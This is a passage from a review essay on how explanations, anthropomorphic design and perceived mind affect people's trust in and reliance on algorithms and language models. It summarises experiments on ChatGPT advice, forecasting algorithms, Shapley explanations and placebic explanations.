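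There is little sign that this vigilance made people more accurate. Half of the inconsistent answers were correct, so by the formula in the previous section, extra caution improves accuracy only if it leads viewers to reject more wrong answers than right ones. Chen and colleagues' appendix breaks accuracy down by whether Theta contradicted itself, but not by video. Across all participants, contradictions cut reliance by 23 percentage points, but accuracy barely differed, at 45.1 percent with consistent answers and 44.9 percent with inconsistent ones. The machine video reduced reliance on the inconsistent answers by a few points more, and it would be surprising if this smaller reduction fell mainly on wrong answers when the larger one did not.

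The choice of questions explains part of this. The researchers used questions that most people don't know the answers to and often guess wrong, and participants got fewer than half of them right, which is worse than chance. Someone who noticed the contradiction about food and switched to 30 seconds moved from the right answer to the wrong one. Outside the experiment, a model that contradicts itself is probably wrong more often than one that doesn't, so the machine viewers' caution could help them there. In the experiment, the video made people more responsive to contradictions, but the researchers had designed it so that contradictions didn't help identify wrong answers.

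The explanation of next-word prediction had not lowered people's opinion of language models' intellect, but answering eight questions with Theta, which kept contradicting itself, may have done so for some. Companion viewers who had already answered the questions rated language models' cognitive capacities at 5.41, compared with 5.83 among those who had not. For tool viewers the figures were 4.79 and 5.33. The evidence is not strong, since there was no reliable difference across the whole sample and the result for companion viewers only just reached statistical significance. Waytz and colleagues' finding that people see more of a mind in computers that malfunction concerns a different measure. Their participants rated whether a computer seemed to have a mind of its own, while the ratings that fell here were for capacities such as knowing and reasoning. Ratings of intentions, beliefs and free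 will did not fall after people used Theta.

Ratings of the cognitive capacities were also linked to reliance. Participants who rated these capacities one point higher had about 18 percent higher odds of agreeing with Theta on a given question. Chen and colleagues found no such link for the emotional capacities. These are correlations from an exploratory analysis, and people who already think well of AI may both rate it highly and follow its answers.

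## Whether seeing a mind in a machine raises trust in it

People who warn about humanlike AI often assume that seeing a mind in a system makes people trust it more. If so, an explanation that makes a system seem less mind-like should also lower trust. Some of the evidence for this assumption comes from machines with humanlike features. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Waytz, Heafner and Epley in which people drove a car themselves, rode in a self-driving car, or rode in a self-driving car with a name (Iris), a gender and a recorded human voice. People anthropomorphised Iris most and trusted it most. But a voice might also make a car seem better engineered, and we can't tell from the experiment which impression raised trust.

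### Sending money to robots

*Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust* (Oudah, Makovi and colleagues, 2024) used two games from economics to separate the effects of perceived agency and perceived experience. In the dictator game, a participant receives money and decides how much to give a partner, who has no say. The amount given measures altruism. In the trust game, the experimenters triple whatever the participant sends, and the partner decides how much to return. A participant who expects the partner to split the money evenly should send everything, and one who expects nothing back should keep it all.

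In one experiment, 730 US adults played both games with six robots, each represented by a picture of a face somewhere between machine-like and human-like. Participants later rated each face for agency and experience. Perceived experience accounted for 91 percent of the variation in what the robots received in the dictator game, and perceived agency accounted for 65 percent in the trust game. Judging by the significance levels, these percentages seem to be based on only six data points, one average per face, so they don't show how much a person's trust depends on the agency that person sees. Perceived agency also correlated at 0.90 with how pleasant people found the face, so participants may have sent more money to faces they found more pleasant.

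Differences between the pictures could have explained the result, so the researchers ran another experiment with 150 new participants and varied a written description instead. It said that a robot was or was not capable of feeling pain, and that it was or was not capable of "planning actions and exercising self-control" (agency). Participants sent more to robots with agency in the trust game and gave more to robots that could feel pain in the dictator game. Each pattern held regardless of the other trait. The amounts differed reliably across the four descriptions (p < 0.001), though the researchers plotted the averages without stating them. Which of two pictures they used no longer made a measurable difference.

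This is causal evidence that perceived agency raises trust, specifically trust that a partner will choose to repay money. A partner that can't plan or control itself can't decide to repay anyone, so sending it money is a bad bet. By contrast, someone who asks a language model for the boiling point of ethanol doesn't depend on the model choosing to be fair. The descriptions also just stated what the robot could do, like most of the remarks that children heard about Nao, and didn't explain how it worked.

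### Taking advice from ChatGPT

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, studied a situation closer to everyday use. In the summer of 2024, 410 US adults answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what ChatGPT had supposedly chosen and could change their answer. The advice came from earlier human participants and was right 62 percent of the time, about as often as the new participants' own first answers.

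Participants also rated, from 1 to 100, how capable ChatGPT was of conscious experience and of 20 other mental states. Ratings averaged 59 for the ten states used to measure intelligence, including knowing, planning and reasoning, and 12 for the ten used to measure experience, such as fear, guilt and happiness.

When the advice contradicted their answer, participants switched 58 percent of the time. Those who thought ChatGPT more intelligent switched more often. Among people who credited it with almost no experience, the regression implies that those who rated its intelligence 25 points higher switched about 8 percentage points more often. People who credited ChatGPT with more experience switched less, although this link was weaker. Ratings of consciousness correlated slightly negatively with switching (−0.10), and there was strong evidence against a positive correlation. Chen and colleagues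 found a similar pattern in people's reliance on Theta.

Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people treat knowledge and memory as signs that a system is reliable, and emotions as a sign that it may be volatile or biased. That is plausible, but the results are correlational. People who already depend on ChatGPT might call it intelligent because they depend on it. However, participants gave it similar intelligence ratings whether they rated it before or after taking its advice, which is some evidence against this.

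People who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT said on the questionnaire that they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they did not follow the advice more. A researcher who had asked only about trust would have concluded that seeing consciousness in a chatbot makes people depend on it.

Following the advice also barely changed participants' accuracy, which was 62.7 percent before they saw it and 63.1 percent afterwards. Each question had two possible answers, so when the advice contradicted a participant's answer, exactly one of the two was right. Participants and the advice were right about equally often overall, so the advice was right in only about half of these cases. Switching answers more often therefore did not improve accuracy on average, however intelligent ChatGPT seemed. Participants who happened to receive more accurate advice were no more willing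 to accept it.

### How many people think ChatGPT might be conscious

Colombatto and Fleming had asked the same question about consciousness in a July 2023 survey of 300 US residents. According to the University of Waterloo, two-thirds of them attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, and people who used it more attributed more consciousness to it. The share was 57 percent in the 2024 experiment. *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* reports 74 percent among 1,736 people in Poland.

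These figures are far higher than in the survey that Ladak and colleagues cite, where 10 percent of Americans believed that ChatGPT was sentient. Much of the gap probably comes from the scale. The researchers counted any rating above 1 out of 100 as attributing some consciousness, and the median rating in 2024 was 6. A person who picks 5 may mean only that they can't rule out consciousness.

The link between using AI and seeing consciousness in it also became less simple in 2024. Frequent chatbot users did not rate ChatGPT as measurably more conscious than infrequent users did. Frequent users of social AI applications such as Replika did give higher ratings, but they took less of ChatGPT's advice, the opposite of what warnings about anthropomorphism would predict. Both surveys are correlational, so they can't show whether using AI companions leads people to see consciousness in machines or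 whether people who already see it are drawn to AI companions.

### Changing how warm, competent or human a chatbot seems

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, varied how a chatbot behaved. Their 115 participants, with an average age of 21, had more than 2,000 exchanges with a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0. For 58 of them, instructions to the model set its warmth and competence at a minimal, medium or maximal level. For the other 57, the instructions set its cognitive empathy (working out what the user is feeling) and affective empathy (seeming to share the feeling). Each participant talked to the chatbot under every combination of levels in their group and rated it on seven-point scales. The table shows how much ratings changed between the minimal and maximal levels.

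| What the researchers increased | Change in human-likeness | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | no reliable change | +2.31 |
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | no reliable change |

Competence had by far the largest effect on trust and no measurable effect on how human the chatbot seemed. Because the researchers controlled the chatbot's behaviour, this is causal evidence that trust can rise a lot without the chatbot seeming more human. Most of the gain in trust, 1.97 points, came between minimal and medium competence. The instructions changed what the chatbot said as well as its tone, so the least competent version probably gave worse answers and deserved less trust.

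Warmth raised ratings of both human-likeness and trust, which is consistent with the usual assumption, but some of the extra trust could be due to perceived competence. Participants rated the warmest chatbots 0.40 points more competent than the coldest ones. The conversation topic, which the researchers assigned at random, again affected the two ratings differently. In the half of the study on warmth and competence, people who discussed relationships or healthy living rated the chatbot's human-likeness at 4.09, compared with 3.32 for those who discussed biology or history, but trust did not measurably differ between the groups.

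*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test with 2,400 people in six countries. The most humanlike chatbot had a name and a human emoji, replied at varying speeds, wrote informally and asked friendly follow-up questions. Users rated it 0.39 points more humanlike on a five-point scale than the plainest version, but no more intelligent, competent or conscious. Trust, which the researchers measured with survey questions and a trust game for real money, did not rise consistently. The same design could raise trust in one country and lower it in another. This fits the idea that human-likeness matters to trust mainly when it makes a system seem more capable, but doesn't explain the differences between countries.

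In a related survey of 1,100 users by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, people seldom thought about minds unless asked. After a four-minute chat, 75 percent rated the chatbot as at least somewhat conscious. But when asked an open question about what had made it seem human or not, 32 percent mentioned the flow of conversation and fewer than 0.5 percent mentioned consciousness. An explanation that changed people's view of machine consciousness might therefore not change most of what makes a chatbot seem human.

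Cohn and colleagues looked at two simpler cues, a voice and the word "I". They re-analysed data from 1,485 US adults in an experiment first reported in *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues, 2024). Participants submitted 20 prepared questions, on topics such as cooking and medication, to what they thought was a working system. Some only read the system's answers, while others also heard them in a synthetic voice. The answers began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

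The voice made people rate the system as slightly more humanlike and its answers as slightly more accurate. The pronoun had no measurable effect on either rating, perhaps because participants stopped noticing an opening they saw 20 times. These comparisons are causal, but they don't establish that the system seemed more accurate because it seemed more human. The anthropomorphism scale included a rating from "incompetent" to "competent", which the voice also raised.

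The differences between age groups are correlational. Participants aged 18 to 26 saw the least human-likeness and also gave low ratings for trust and accuracy, as the usual assumption predicts. Contrary to that assumption, Cohn and colleagues found that Baby Boomers, aged 58 to 77, saw more human-likeness than average but rated the answers as less accurate than average. Every answer in the experiment was accurate, so the more sceptical groups' ratings were less correct, and the experiment couldn't test whether their scepticism would help them catch a wrong answer.

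### When a loss of perceived mind would lower trust

People would probably rely less on a system for factual questions if they were convinced that it can't reason or doesn't know much, because perceived competence predicts trust in nearly all of these studies. Convincing them that it has no feelings or consciousness should have little effect. The video about next-word prediction left reliance on Theta almost unchanged, perhaps because it had not lowered viewers' opinion of how much language models know. In the *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) experiment, trust in a chatbot's competence was the only kind of trust measured that predicted whether people relied on it after a conversation (standardised coefficient 0.21). People with greater AI literacy also relied on it more (0.18), though both links are correlational.

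Seeing less agency in a system should affect people's trust more when they depend on what it will choose to do. The experiment by Oudah and colleagues, which used written descriptions, shows this for money, and a person deciding whether to let a program manage a budget may reason similarly. The children who trusted a robot less when it seemed less humanlike were answering questions about honesty and secrets, which also concern its choices. Such a fall in trust is sometimes misplaced, since whether a secret told to a chatbot stays private depends mostly on the company that stores the conversation.

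The effect is harder to predict for advice about relationships or mental health. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that a capacity for emotion may matter more for such advice than it did for questions about population. Kadambi and colleagues found little sign of this. Trust was no higher when the chatbot seemed to share a user's feelings or when the topic was personal. But they asked people how much they trusted the chatbot and did not measure whether anyone took its advice. Someone who becomes convinced that a chatbot has never felt anything might stop taking its advice about whether to leave a partner but still let it check her tax return.

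## How learning an algorithm's procedure changes judgments of its competence

People rely more on systems they consider competent, so an explanation could change their reliance by changing how competent a system seems. A description of a procedure usually doesn't include how often it gets things right, so people have to judge that themselves, and one way is to compare the procedure with the task. If predicting sales seems hard and the program turns out to add up ten numbers and divide by ten, they may conclude that it can't predict well. Weizenbaum's reader thinks "I could have written that" and stops seeing intelligence. Here the same thought leads people to doubt the program's accuracy, which is a mistake whenever a simple procedure is good enough.

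### The same advice from an average and a neural network

A team at the University of Cologne built a program that tells an equipment manufacturer which spare parts to stock. The company decided to show its planners how the program worked because it expected them to follow the recommendations more closely as a result. *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency* (Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues, 2021) tested that expectation on 541 students. In each of 15 rounds, students chose which of 15 bicycle parts to take to a repair job without exceeding a weight limit. They knew each part's weight and the chance that the job would require it. All the students saw a program's recommendation, but only some learned how the program chose the parts. The program divided each part's chance of being needed by its weight, then picked parts from the highest ratio down until it reached the limit.

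The program's recommendation was the best possible choice in every round. Students who had read an explanation of the procedure adopted the recommendation in full 69.3 percent of the time, compared with 76.9 percent for students who knew nothing about the procedure. The explanation also lowered the program's ratings on a seven-point scale, from 5.7 to 5.3 for technical competence and from 5.0 to 4.6 for reliability. Yet 95 percent of the students surveyed in the same class had said they would want to know how such a program works.

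In *Keep It Mystic*, Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues (2020) reported a similar result for a forecasting task. Participants who read about a simple but optimal procedure understood it better than those who did not, but they thought its advice less valuable, used it less and made worse forecasts.

These results could mean that people dislike knowing any procedure, or only a simple one. To find out, Haubitz and colleagues recruited 509 people online and showed them charts of unit sales for ten products over ten periods. Participants forecast sales for the eleventh period, saw a program's forecast and could then revise their own. They earned up to ten cents per product for accuracy. One group learned only that an algorithm had made the forecasts. Another learned that the algorithm averaged sales from the ten periods. The third read an introduction to neural networks and the calculations needed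 to reproduce a forecast. All three groups saw the same numbers.

The researchers had generated each product's sales figures to vary randomly around a constant level, so the average is the best available forecast. If a product sells 1,000 units in a typical period, a single period will usually be off by about 300. Averaging ten periods partly cancels the highs and lows, which reduces the typical error to 300/√10, or about 95.

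The researchers measured how far people moved toward the advice:

weight on advice = (first forecast − final forecast) / (first forecast − advice)

Someone who first forecasts 800, sees advice of 1,000 and settles on 900 has given the advice a weight of 50 percent.

| | No explanation | Average explained | Neural network explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I understood how the algorithm derived its recommendations" (1–7) | 3.65 | 6.36 | 4.64 |
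| Expected value of the advice (1–7) | 5.57 | 4.90 | 5.47 |
| Complexity for the task (4 = appropriate) | not asked | 3.02 | 4.55 |
| Weight on advice | 49.3% | 36.5% | 55.6% |
| Average error of final forecast (units) | 111.2 | 135.0 | 106.8 |

The people who understood the program best used it least, and their errors were 21 percent larger than those of people who had read no explanation. The neural network explanation led people to use the advice slightly more but did not measurably improve their forecasts. The program's forecasts were off by 66.2 units, so on average people in every group would have been more accurate if they had copied them.

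In the journal version, *The risk of algorithm transparency* (Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, 2022), people who knew the algorithm used an average ignored its advice completely in 42 percent of their decisions, compared with 23 percent for those given no explanation and 20 percent for those who had read about the neural network. Most of the drop in the average weight given to the advice therefore came from people dismissing it completely, not from everyone trusting it slightly less.

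### The plateau curve

After their final forecasts, participants in the two groups with explanations rated whether the procedure was too simple for the task, appropriate or too complex. Haubitz and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the relationship between these ratings and the weight participants put on the advice. They let the data determine where the lines met, which was at 4, the rating for "appropriate". Below 4, each step toward "too simple" was associated with 15 percentage points less weight on the advice, so someone who rated the procedure 2 would put about 30 points less weight on it than someone who rated it 4. Above 4, each step toward "too complex" was associated with about one percentage point more weight, which was too small to distinguish from no change. The researchers call this pattern a plateau curve.

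Once the analysis included these ratings, the procedure people had read about no longer made a reliable difference. This suggests that people reacted to a mismatch between procedure and task rather than to averages themselves. But they gave the ratings after deciding how much to use the advice, so some may have justified ignoring the advice by calling the procedure too simple.

A second experiment, in September 2021, provides better evidence. This time the researchers told everyone at the start that sales of each product fluctuate randomly around a constant level, and they replaced the neural network with a statistical procedure that checks for a trend before forecasting. An average is clearly suitable for sales with no trend, and the penalty for explaining it disappeared. The three groups gave the advice similar weight, and errors were 121.1 units with the average explained and 118.1 with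 no explanation. The plateau curve appeared again across individuals.

Describing the task therefore seems to have prevented the harm that the one-sentence explanation of the algorithm had done. But this compares two experiments run 16 months apart, and the researchers did not randomly assign people to learn about the task. People given no explanation also felt they understood the program better than those given none in 2020 (5.05 against 3.65), perhaps because many had guessed that it used an average.

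The flat part of the curve is also a concern, because people did not mark a program down for being needlessly complicated, even when they only partly understood it. This did no harm in these experiments because the advice was always good, but people might be just as lenient toward a complicated program that forecasts badly. In terms of the accuracy formula given earlier, the Cologne team measured how explanations change the use of good advice, but not whether explanations help people reject bad advice.

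### People who know less about AI

The Cologne participants learned about one particular program, whereas *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) examined people's knowledge of AI in general. It found that people who knew less were more willing to use AI. Among 234 students, those who scored lower on a 25-question test were more inclined to have a chatbot write their assignments. Among 401 online workers, lower scorers on a different test reported using AI tools more often over the previous six months. In four polls, between 64 and 74 percent of respondents predicted the opposite, and all 36 insurance executives in another survey said they would aim AI products at customers who know more about AI.

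Tully and colleagues argue that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works, especially when it does something that seems to require a human quality such as humour, and that the awe they feel makes them want to use it. A survey of 1,000 people fits this account. For each additional question people answered correctly on a 17-question test, they agreed 0.13 points less, on a seven-point scale, that AI seems magical, and were 0.04 points less receptive to AI. These differences are small, since people one standard deviation apart on the test would differ by about 0.3 points on magic and 0.1 on receptivity.

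In the same survey, people rated AI 0.07 points more capable for each additional question they answered correctly. A separate survey of 203 people, covering 26 tasks from predicting how funny a joke is to hiring employees, found no measurable link between knowledge and perceived capability. Perceived capability therefore does not explain why less knowledgeable people were more receptive to AI. However, the larger survey measured receptivity loosely. Its measure included agreement that AI products will "profoundly change my daily life", which a person can believe without wanting to use them.

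All of these findings are correlational, and the tests covered much more than how AI works. The 25-question test includes questions about American health privacy law and security standards for card payments. The 17-question test has a question about where AI typically excels, for which "pattern recognition" is a correct answer but "creativity" is not. People who are impressed by AI's creativity lose a mark, and they are probably also keener to let it do creative work. One question can't account for the whole link, but it shows how a knowledge test can partly measure enthusiasm.

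Tully and colleagues ran two randomised experiments, but neither changed how much people knew about AI. In one, 1,006 people said whether they would prefer a human or an AI to carry out ten tasks. Among the half given tasks that seem to call for human qualities, such as end-of-life counselling, people who scored lower on AI knowledge were more favourable to AI. Among the half given tasks such as analysing medical test results, higher scorers were more favourable. The other experiment varied the supposed cause directly by describing AI-written music to 1,032 participants as either "enchanting and magical" or "practical and efficient". Participants then rated how likely they were to use AI to write a birthday song for a friend, and the two groups' ratings differed by only 0.02 points on a seven-point scale.

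The researchers warn that demystifying AI may reduce its appeal, but they did not test this and leave the effects of teaching people about AI to future research. Their results are also hard to apply to the Cologne experiments. More knowledgeable people would probably welcome AI for sales forecasting, yet learning about the average made people use the program less. People can know about AI in general without knowing that a particular program is simple.

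### How much explanation helps

People's reactions may also depend on how much they learn about the algorithm. In *How Much Information* (2016), Kizilcec tested three levels of explanation on 103 students in an online course, who graded each other's essays before an algorithm adjusted the grades. The middle group read a paragraph about the grading process. According to an account on The Living Library, the group given the most explanation also saw the raw scores from their classmates and how the algorithm had adjusted each one.

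Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, but the paragraph removed this effect. Adding the scores and adjustments brought the effect back. Among students who got roughly the grade they expected, trust did not vary with the amount of explanation.

Kizilcec concluded that designers should offer neither too little transparency nor too much. But the most detailed version didn't just explain more than the middle one; it also showed students their scores. A student who sees that classmates gave her essay 85 and the algorithm lowered the grade to 80 can object to that specific change. A longer description of the procedure, without the scores, might not have upset students.

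Later studies only partly support the idea that a medium level of explanation is best for trust. *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations* (2024) reports a test of three levels of explanation for a program that turns ordinary questions into database queries. Trust fell over the course of the study, and it changed least at the medium level. This resembles Kizilcec's pattern, except that the medium explanation at best limited the decline in trust rather than restoring it. In *Trust in AutoML* (2020), trust ratings for a tool that builds machine-learning models automatically rose when the tool showed either its input data or how it had prepared those data. Haubitz and colleagues cite an opposite result from Springer and Whittaker, whose participants found a mood-detecting algorithm less accurate when they could see more of how it worked, even if its assessment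 matched their expectations.

These studies used different systems and explained different things, so we can't learn much by counting how many found a positive effect. The content of the explanation probably matters more than its length. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (Orgill, Rice and colleagues, 2026) studied a GPT-4-based program that graded students' plain-English descriptions of computer code. Of 155 students, 81 read that the program grades answers on their overall meaning rather than on keywords, that researchers had checked it against real student answers, and that it is about as accurate as a human. They also saw its accuracy on each question. These students rated its accuracy at 0.90 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 0.59 among the rest, but they were not measurably more willing to let it grade them on a test.

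Students may have rated the grader as more accurate simply because they believed the accuracy figures. But the plateau curve suggests another possible reason. Earlier research had found that students often think such graders only look for keywords, which seems too simple for the job. Learning that the grader considers meaning would correct that impression and make it seem more competent. Orgill and colleagues gave students the accuracy figures and the description of the procedure together, so their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

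### When a simple procedure deserves less weight

Simple procedures sometimes fail, and knowing the procedure can reveal when. The rule for choosing bicycle parts was optimal in all 15 rounds, but it isn't always. Suppose the limit is 10 kilograms. One part weighs 6 kilograms and has a 12 percent chance of being the one needed, while two others weigh 5 kilograms each and have a 9 percent chance each. The program picks the first part because it has the highest chance per kilogram, which leaves no room for either of the others. Taking the other two instead would have raised the chance of having the right part to 18 percent. A student who noticed this weakness would have had good reason to check the program's choices, but not to reject one without finding a better one.

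For forecasts, statistics gives a more precise answer. Suppose a person and a program make independent errors that are as likely to be too high as too low, and their typical sizes (standard deviations) are *h* for the person and *m* for the program. The final forecast will be most accurate if

weight on advice = *h*² / (*h*² + *m*²)

If the person is typically off by 200 units and the program by 100, the best weight on the program's forecast is 80 percent, and the combined forecast is off by about 89, less than either alone. Suppose the person then learns that the program only takes an average, decides that it is as inaccurate as she is, and lowers the weight to 50 percent. That is the best weight if she is right, but if she is wrong, her typical error rises to about 112, more than the 100 she would get by copying the program's forecast. Whether she should discount the advice therefore depends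 on whether the procedure is good evidence of the program's errors.

In the first forecasting experiment, the program's simplicity was poor evidence that it forecast badly. Participants couldn't be sure of that, because ten noisy sales figures can look like a trend, and an average would lag behind a real trend. But the alternative to the program was their own reading of the same ten figures. They had no extra knowledge to contribute, and their errors were not independent of the program's, so the best weight to give its forecast was 100 percent. People who called the average too simple seem to have compared it with an ideal forecaster when they should have compared it with their own forecasts.

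The answer changes when a person has information the algorithm lacks. A forecast based on average past sales doesn't account for a half-price offer next week, so a shop manager who knows about the offer should adjust it. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* describes an experiment in which people predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. They tended to give its predictions the same weight for every product, whether or not they had useful information of their own, which increased their errors by 20 to 61 percent. In a second experiment, showing people which inputs the algorithm used helped them decide how to adjust its predictions, even when they couldn't see how it combined those inputs. Listing an algorithm's inputs may therefore improve calibration more than explaining its calculation, because the list helps people decide which predictions to doubt.

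### "It only predicts the next word"

The accuracy of a language model's answer depends on the calculation that turns a question into probabilities for the next word. People often dismiss language models by saying that they only predict the next word. This is true of how a model produces its answers and of the first stage of its training, in which a computer adjusts the model's numbers so that it gives a higher probability to whichever word came next in a text. But it doesn't describe the calculation that produces those probabilities.

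In the Cologne experiment, "it takes the average of ten periods" was a complete procedure that anyone could use to reproduce the forecasts. Calling a language model a next-word predictor is less informative. It is like saying only that the average "predicts the next number," which would also have been true of the neural network and of a program that guessed at random.

Predicting a word can also be as hard as the problem the text is about. To predict what follows "4,817 plus 2,936 equals", a model must have memorised the sum or have some way of adding. Training rewards it for getting such words right but doesn't guarantee that it learns a reliable method. The training objective alone therefore doesn't show whether a model can add, but testing it on sums that are unlikely to appear in its training text would.

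The plateau curve may help explain why viewers of the video about next-word prediction did not lower their ratings of what language models can do. The procedure described in the video may have seemed complex enough for the task. People who hear only the dismissive remark might react more like those who learned about the average. Researchers could test this by giving some people the remark and others the full explanation, then asking both groups whether the procedure seems too simple for answering questions.

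The training objective gives users some reason to be cautious about particular kinds of answer. A model trained only to predict text may repeat a mistake that many people have written down, because the mistake is a likely continuation. Developers try to correct this with further training that rewards better answers, so the risk varies between models. Users who know this can check claims that people often get wrong without concluding that the model is equally unreliable about everything else.

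## How explanations create a false sense of understanding

The people who learned that a program averaged ten sales figures understood it well enough to reproduce its forecasts. Few AI systems are that simple, yet people often overestimate how well they understand one after hearing an explanation. This is an example of the illusion of explanatory depth. A user who feels she understands a system may rely on it more and check it less, even if the explanation taught her nothing.

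### Rating, explaining and rating again

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion in 2002. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, they first taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as a zip and a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step account of how four of the things work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, the ratings fell.

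People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Someone who tries to name the capital of Peru finds out immediately whether she can, but someone who can picture a zip and name the slider and the teeth may not notice that she can't explain how the slider joins the teeth until she starts writing. People also get little practice at explaining mechanisms, and it is hard to tell when such an explanation is complete.

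The illusion of understanding is strong for things with visible parts. A person looking at a bicycle can work out how it moves from the pedals and chain, and she may mistake this for knowing it from memory. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (Zemla and Corral, 2024) cites a study in which most people, including many experts, could not accurately draw or identify the position of a bicycle's pedals, chain and frame. The illusion may also arise because people attend to the parts they can see and neglect the hidden ones, as *Broad effects of shallow understanding* mentions.

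Rozenblit and Keil found that people's first ratings of their own understanding were higher for devices with a larger share of visible parts. But these devices also tended to have fewer parts, so they may be easier to understand. To avoid this problem, Zemla and Corral showed 329 students pictures of the same 41 devices, either whole or with their parts exposed. One picture showed a car with its bonnet open, and another showed a stapler in six pieces. Students who saw whole devices rated their understanding at 5.37 out of 7, compared with 4.22 for those who saw the parts.

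Seeing the parts therefore doesn't always make people overconfident. A bicycle chain looks easy to understand, but looking under a car's bonnet reminds most people how little they know about engines. An explanation of an AI system could make people overconfident or more aware of what they don't know, depending on how simple it makes the system look.

Some of the original drop may have occurred because people misread the first rating question, a possibility that Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) raised in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*. A driver who says she understands how a car works may mean that she can drive one, and realise only after writing about pistons that the researchers meant something else. Misreading can't easily account for the whole drop, because Rozenblit and Keil showed participants a detailed explanation of a ballpoint pen before asking for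 any ratings, and also found the illusion for tides and earthquakes, which nobody operates. The confusion is a real risk with chatbots, though, because a frequent user who knows how to write a request that works may count this as understanding how the chatbot produces its answers.

### Explanations of single predictions

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested for the illusion in people without technical training who saw explanations of a machine-learning model. Participants played private lenders on a website, where a table listed 16 loan requests and the model's estimated risk, as a percentage, that each borrower would miss a payment. The model combined the votes of 100 decision trees and used seven facts about each applicant, such as education and credit history.

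The explanations used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the facts that went into it. Every prediction started from 32 percent, the share of loans in the data that had gone into default. Each fact about the applicant added or subtracted percentage points, and the total was the model's prediction. For one applicant, having three or more dependants took off 7 points. The table used red cells for facts that raised the risk and blue cells for facts that lowered it.

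These numbers can mislead. Suppose that knowing only about an applicant's bad credit record would raise the expected prediction from 32 to 50 percent, knowing only that she is self-employed would leave it at 32, and knowing both would raise it to 70. The credit record adds 18 points if it comes first in the calculation and 38 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 28. Self-employment adds 0 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its value is 10. The two values add up to the full rise of 38 points. A lender who sees "self-employed: +10" may wrongly conclude that self-employment always adds about 10 points. In this model, it raises the risk for people with bad records but makes no difference on average, so it must lower the risk for people with good records.

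The researchers ran the study twice, once with 40 people from a university mailing list, who each joined a video call with a researcher, and once with 107 online workers, who took part on their own. Participants explored the explanations and could change an applicant's details to see what the model would predict. They then wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model worked. Finally, they predicted its output for new applicants and saw how many they had got right. After each stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7.

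| Stage | Video call | Alone online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing their own explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting the model's output | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Over the whole procedure, 63 percent of the video-call group and 72 percent of the online group lowered their rating by at least a point. The online group ended up less confident than before they saw any explanation.

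The test had eight questions. Six asked which of five bands, such as 0 to 20 percent, the model's prediction would fall into, and two asked which of three applicants the model thought riskiest or safest. The video-call group answered 2.85 correctly on average and the online group 2.66, while guessing would have produced about 1.9, so participants had learned a little. No group took the test without seeing the explanations, so the scores don't show how much of this learning came from the explanations.

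These scores are weaker evidence of an illusion than they seem. The researchers had defined a rating of 4 as understanding the relative importance of the facts, and a person can know that credit history matters most without being able to place a prediction in the right band. The change in participants' own ratings is better evidence, because they had seen the scale's definitions at the start and still decided afterwards that they had rated themselves too highly. But disappointment at a low score on a hard test could partly explain that change.

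### Explanations with little or no content

*Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* (Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak, 2024) reports experiments in which people felt they understood an algorithm better merely because they believed they could get an explanation of it. The researchers attribute this effect to a feeling of empowerment, and they found that it could lead people to rely on the algorithm without good reason. The effect depended partly on whether people thought the explanation would help them use the algorithm more effectively. A company could therefore make users feel they understand its algorithm better by adding a "how this works" link, even if nobody opens it.

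People may generally confuse what they could look up with what they know. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that easier access to answers from search engines and AI will strengthen this tendency. But offering people information they don't open does not always make their decisions worse. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, describe a question-answering study in which participants opened at least one of the listed sources only 22 to 28 percent of the time. Even so, they relied less on wrong answers when a language model listed its sources. The researchers had vetted the sources, and the sources' names alone may have helped people judge the answers.

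*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested explanations with almost no content. The idea came from an experiment at a library copier, where a researcher asked people to let her go first. When the favour was small, 60 percent agreed when she gave no reason, 94 percent when she said she was in a rush, and 93 percent when she said only that she had to make copies.

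Thirty people with a background in IT used a mock-up of a diet app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, and ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The last ten read that the app calculated calories and nutritional values from the mother's details, and saw how certain each recommendation was.

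| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Agreed that they felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Chose the recommended salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

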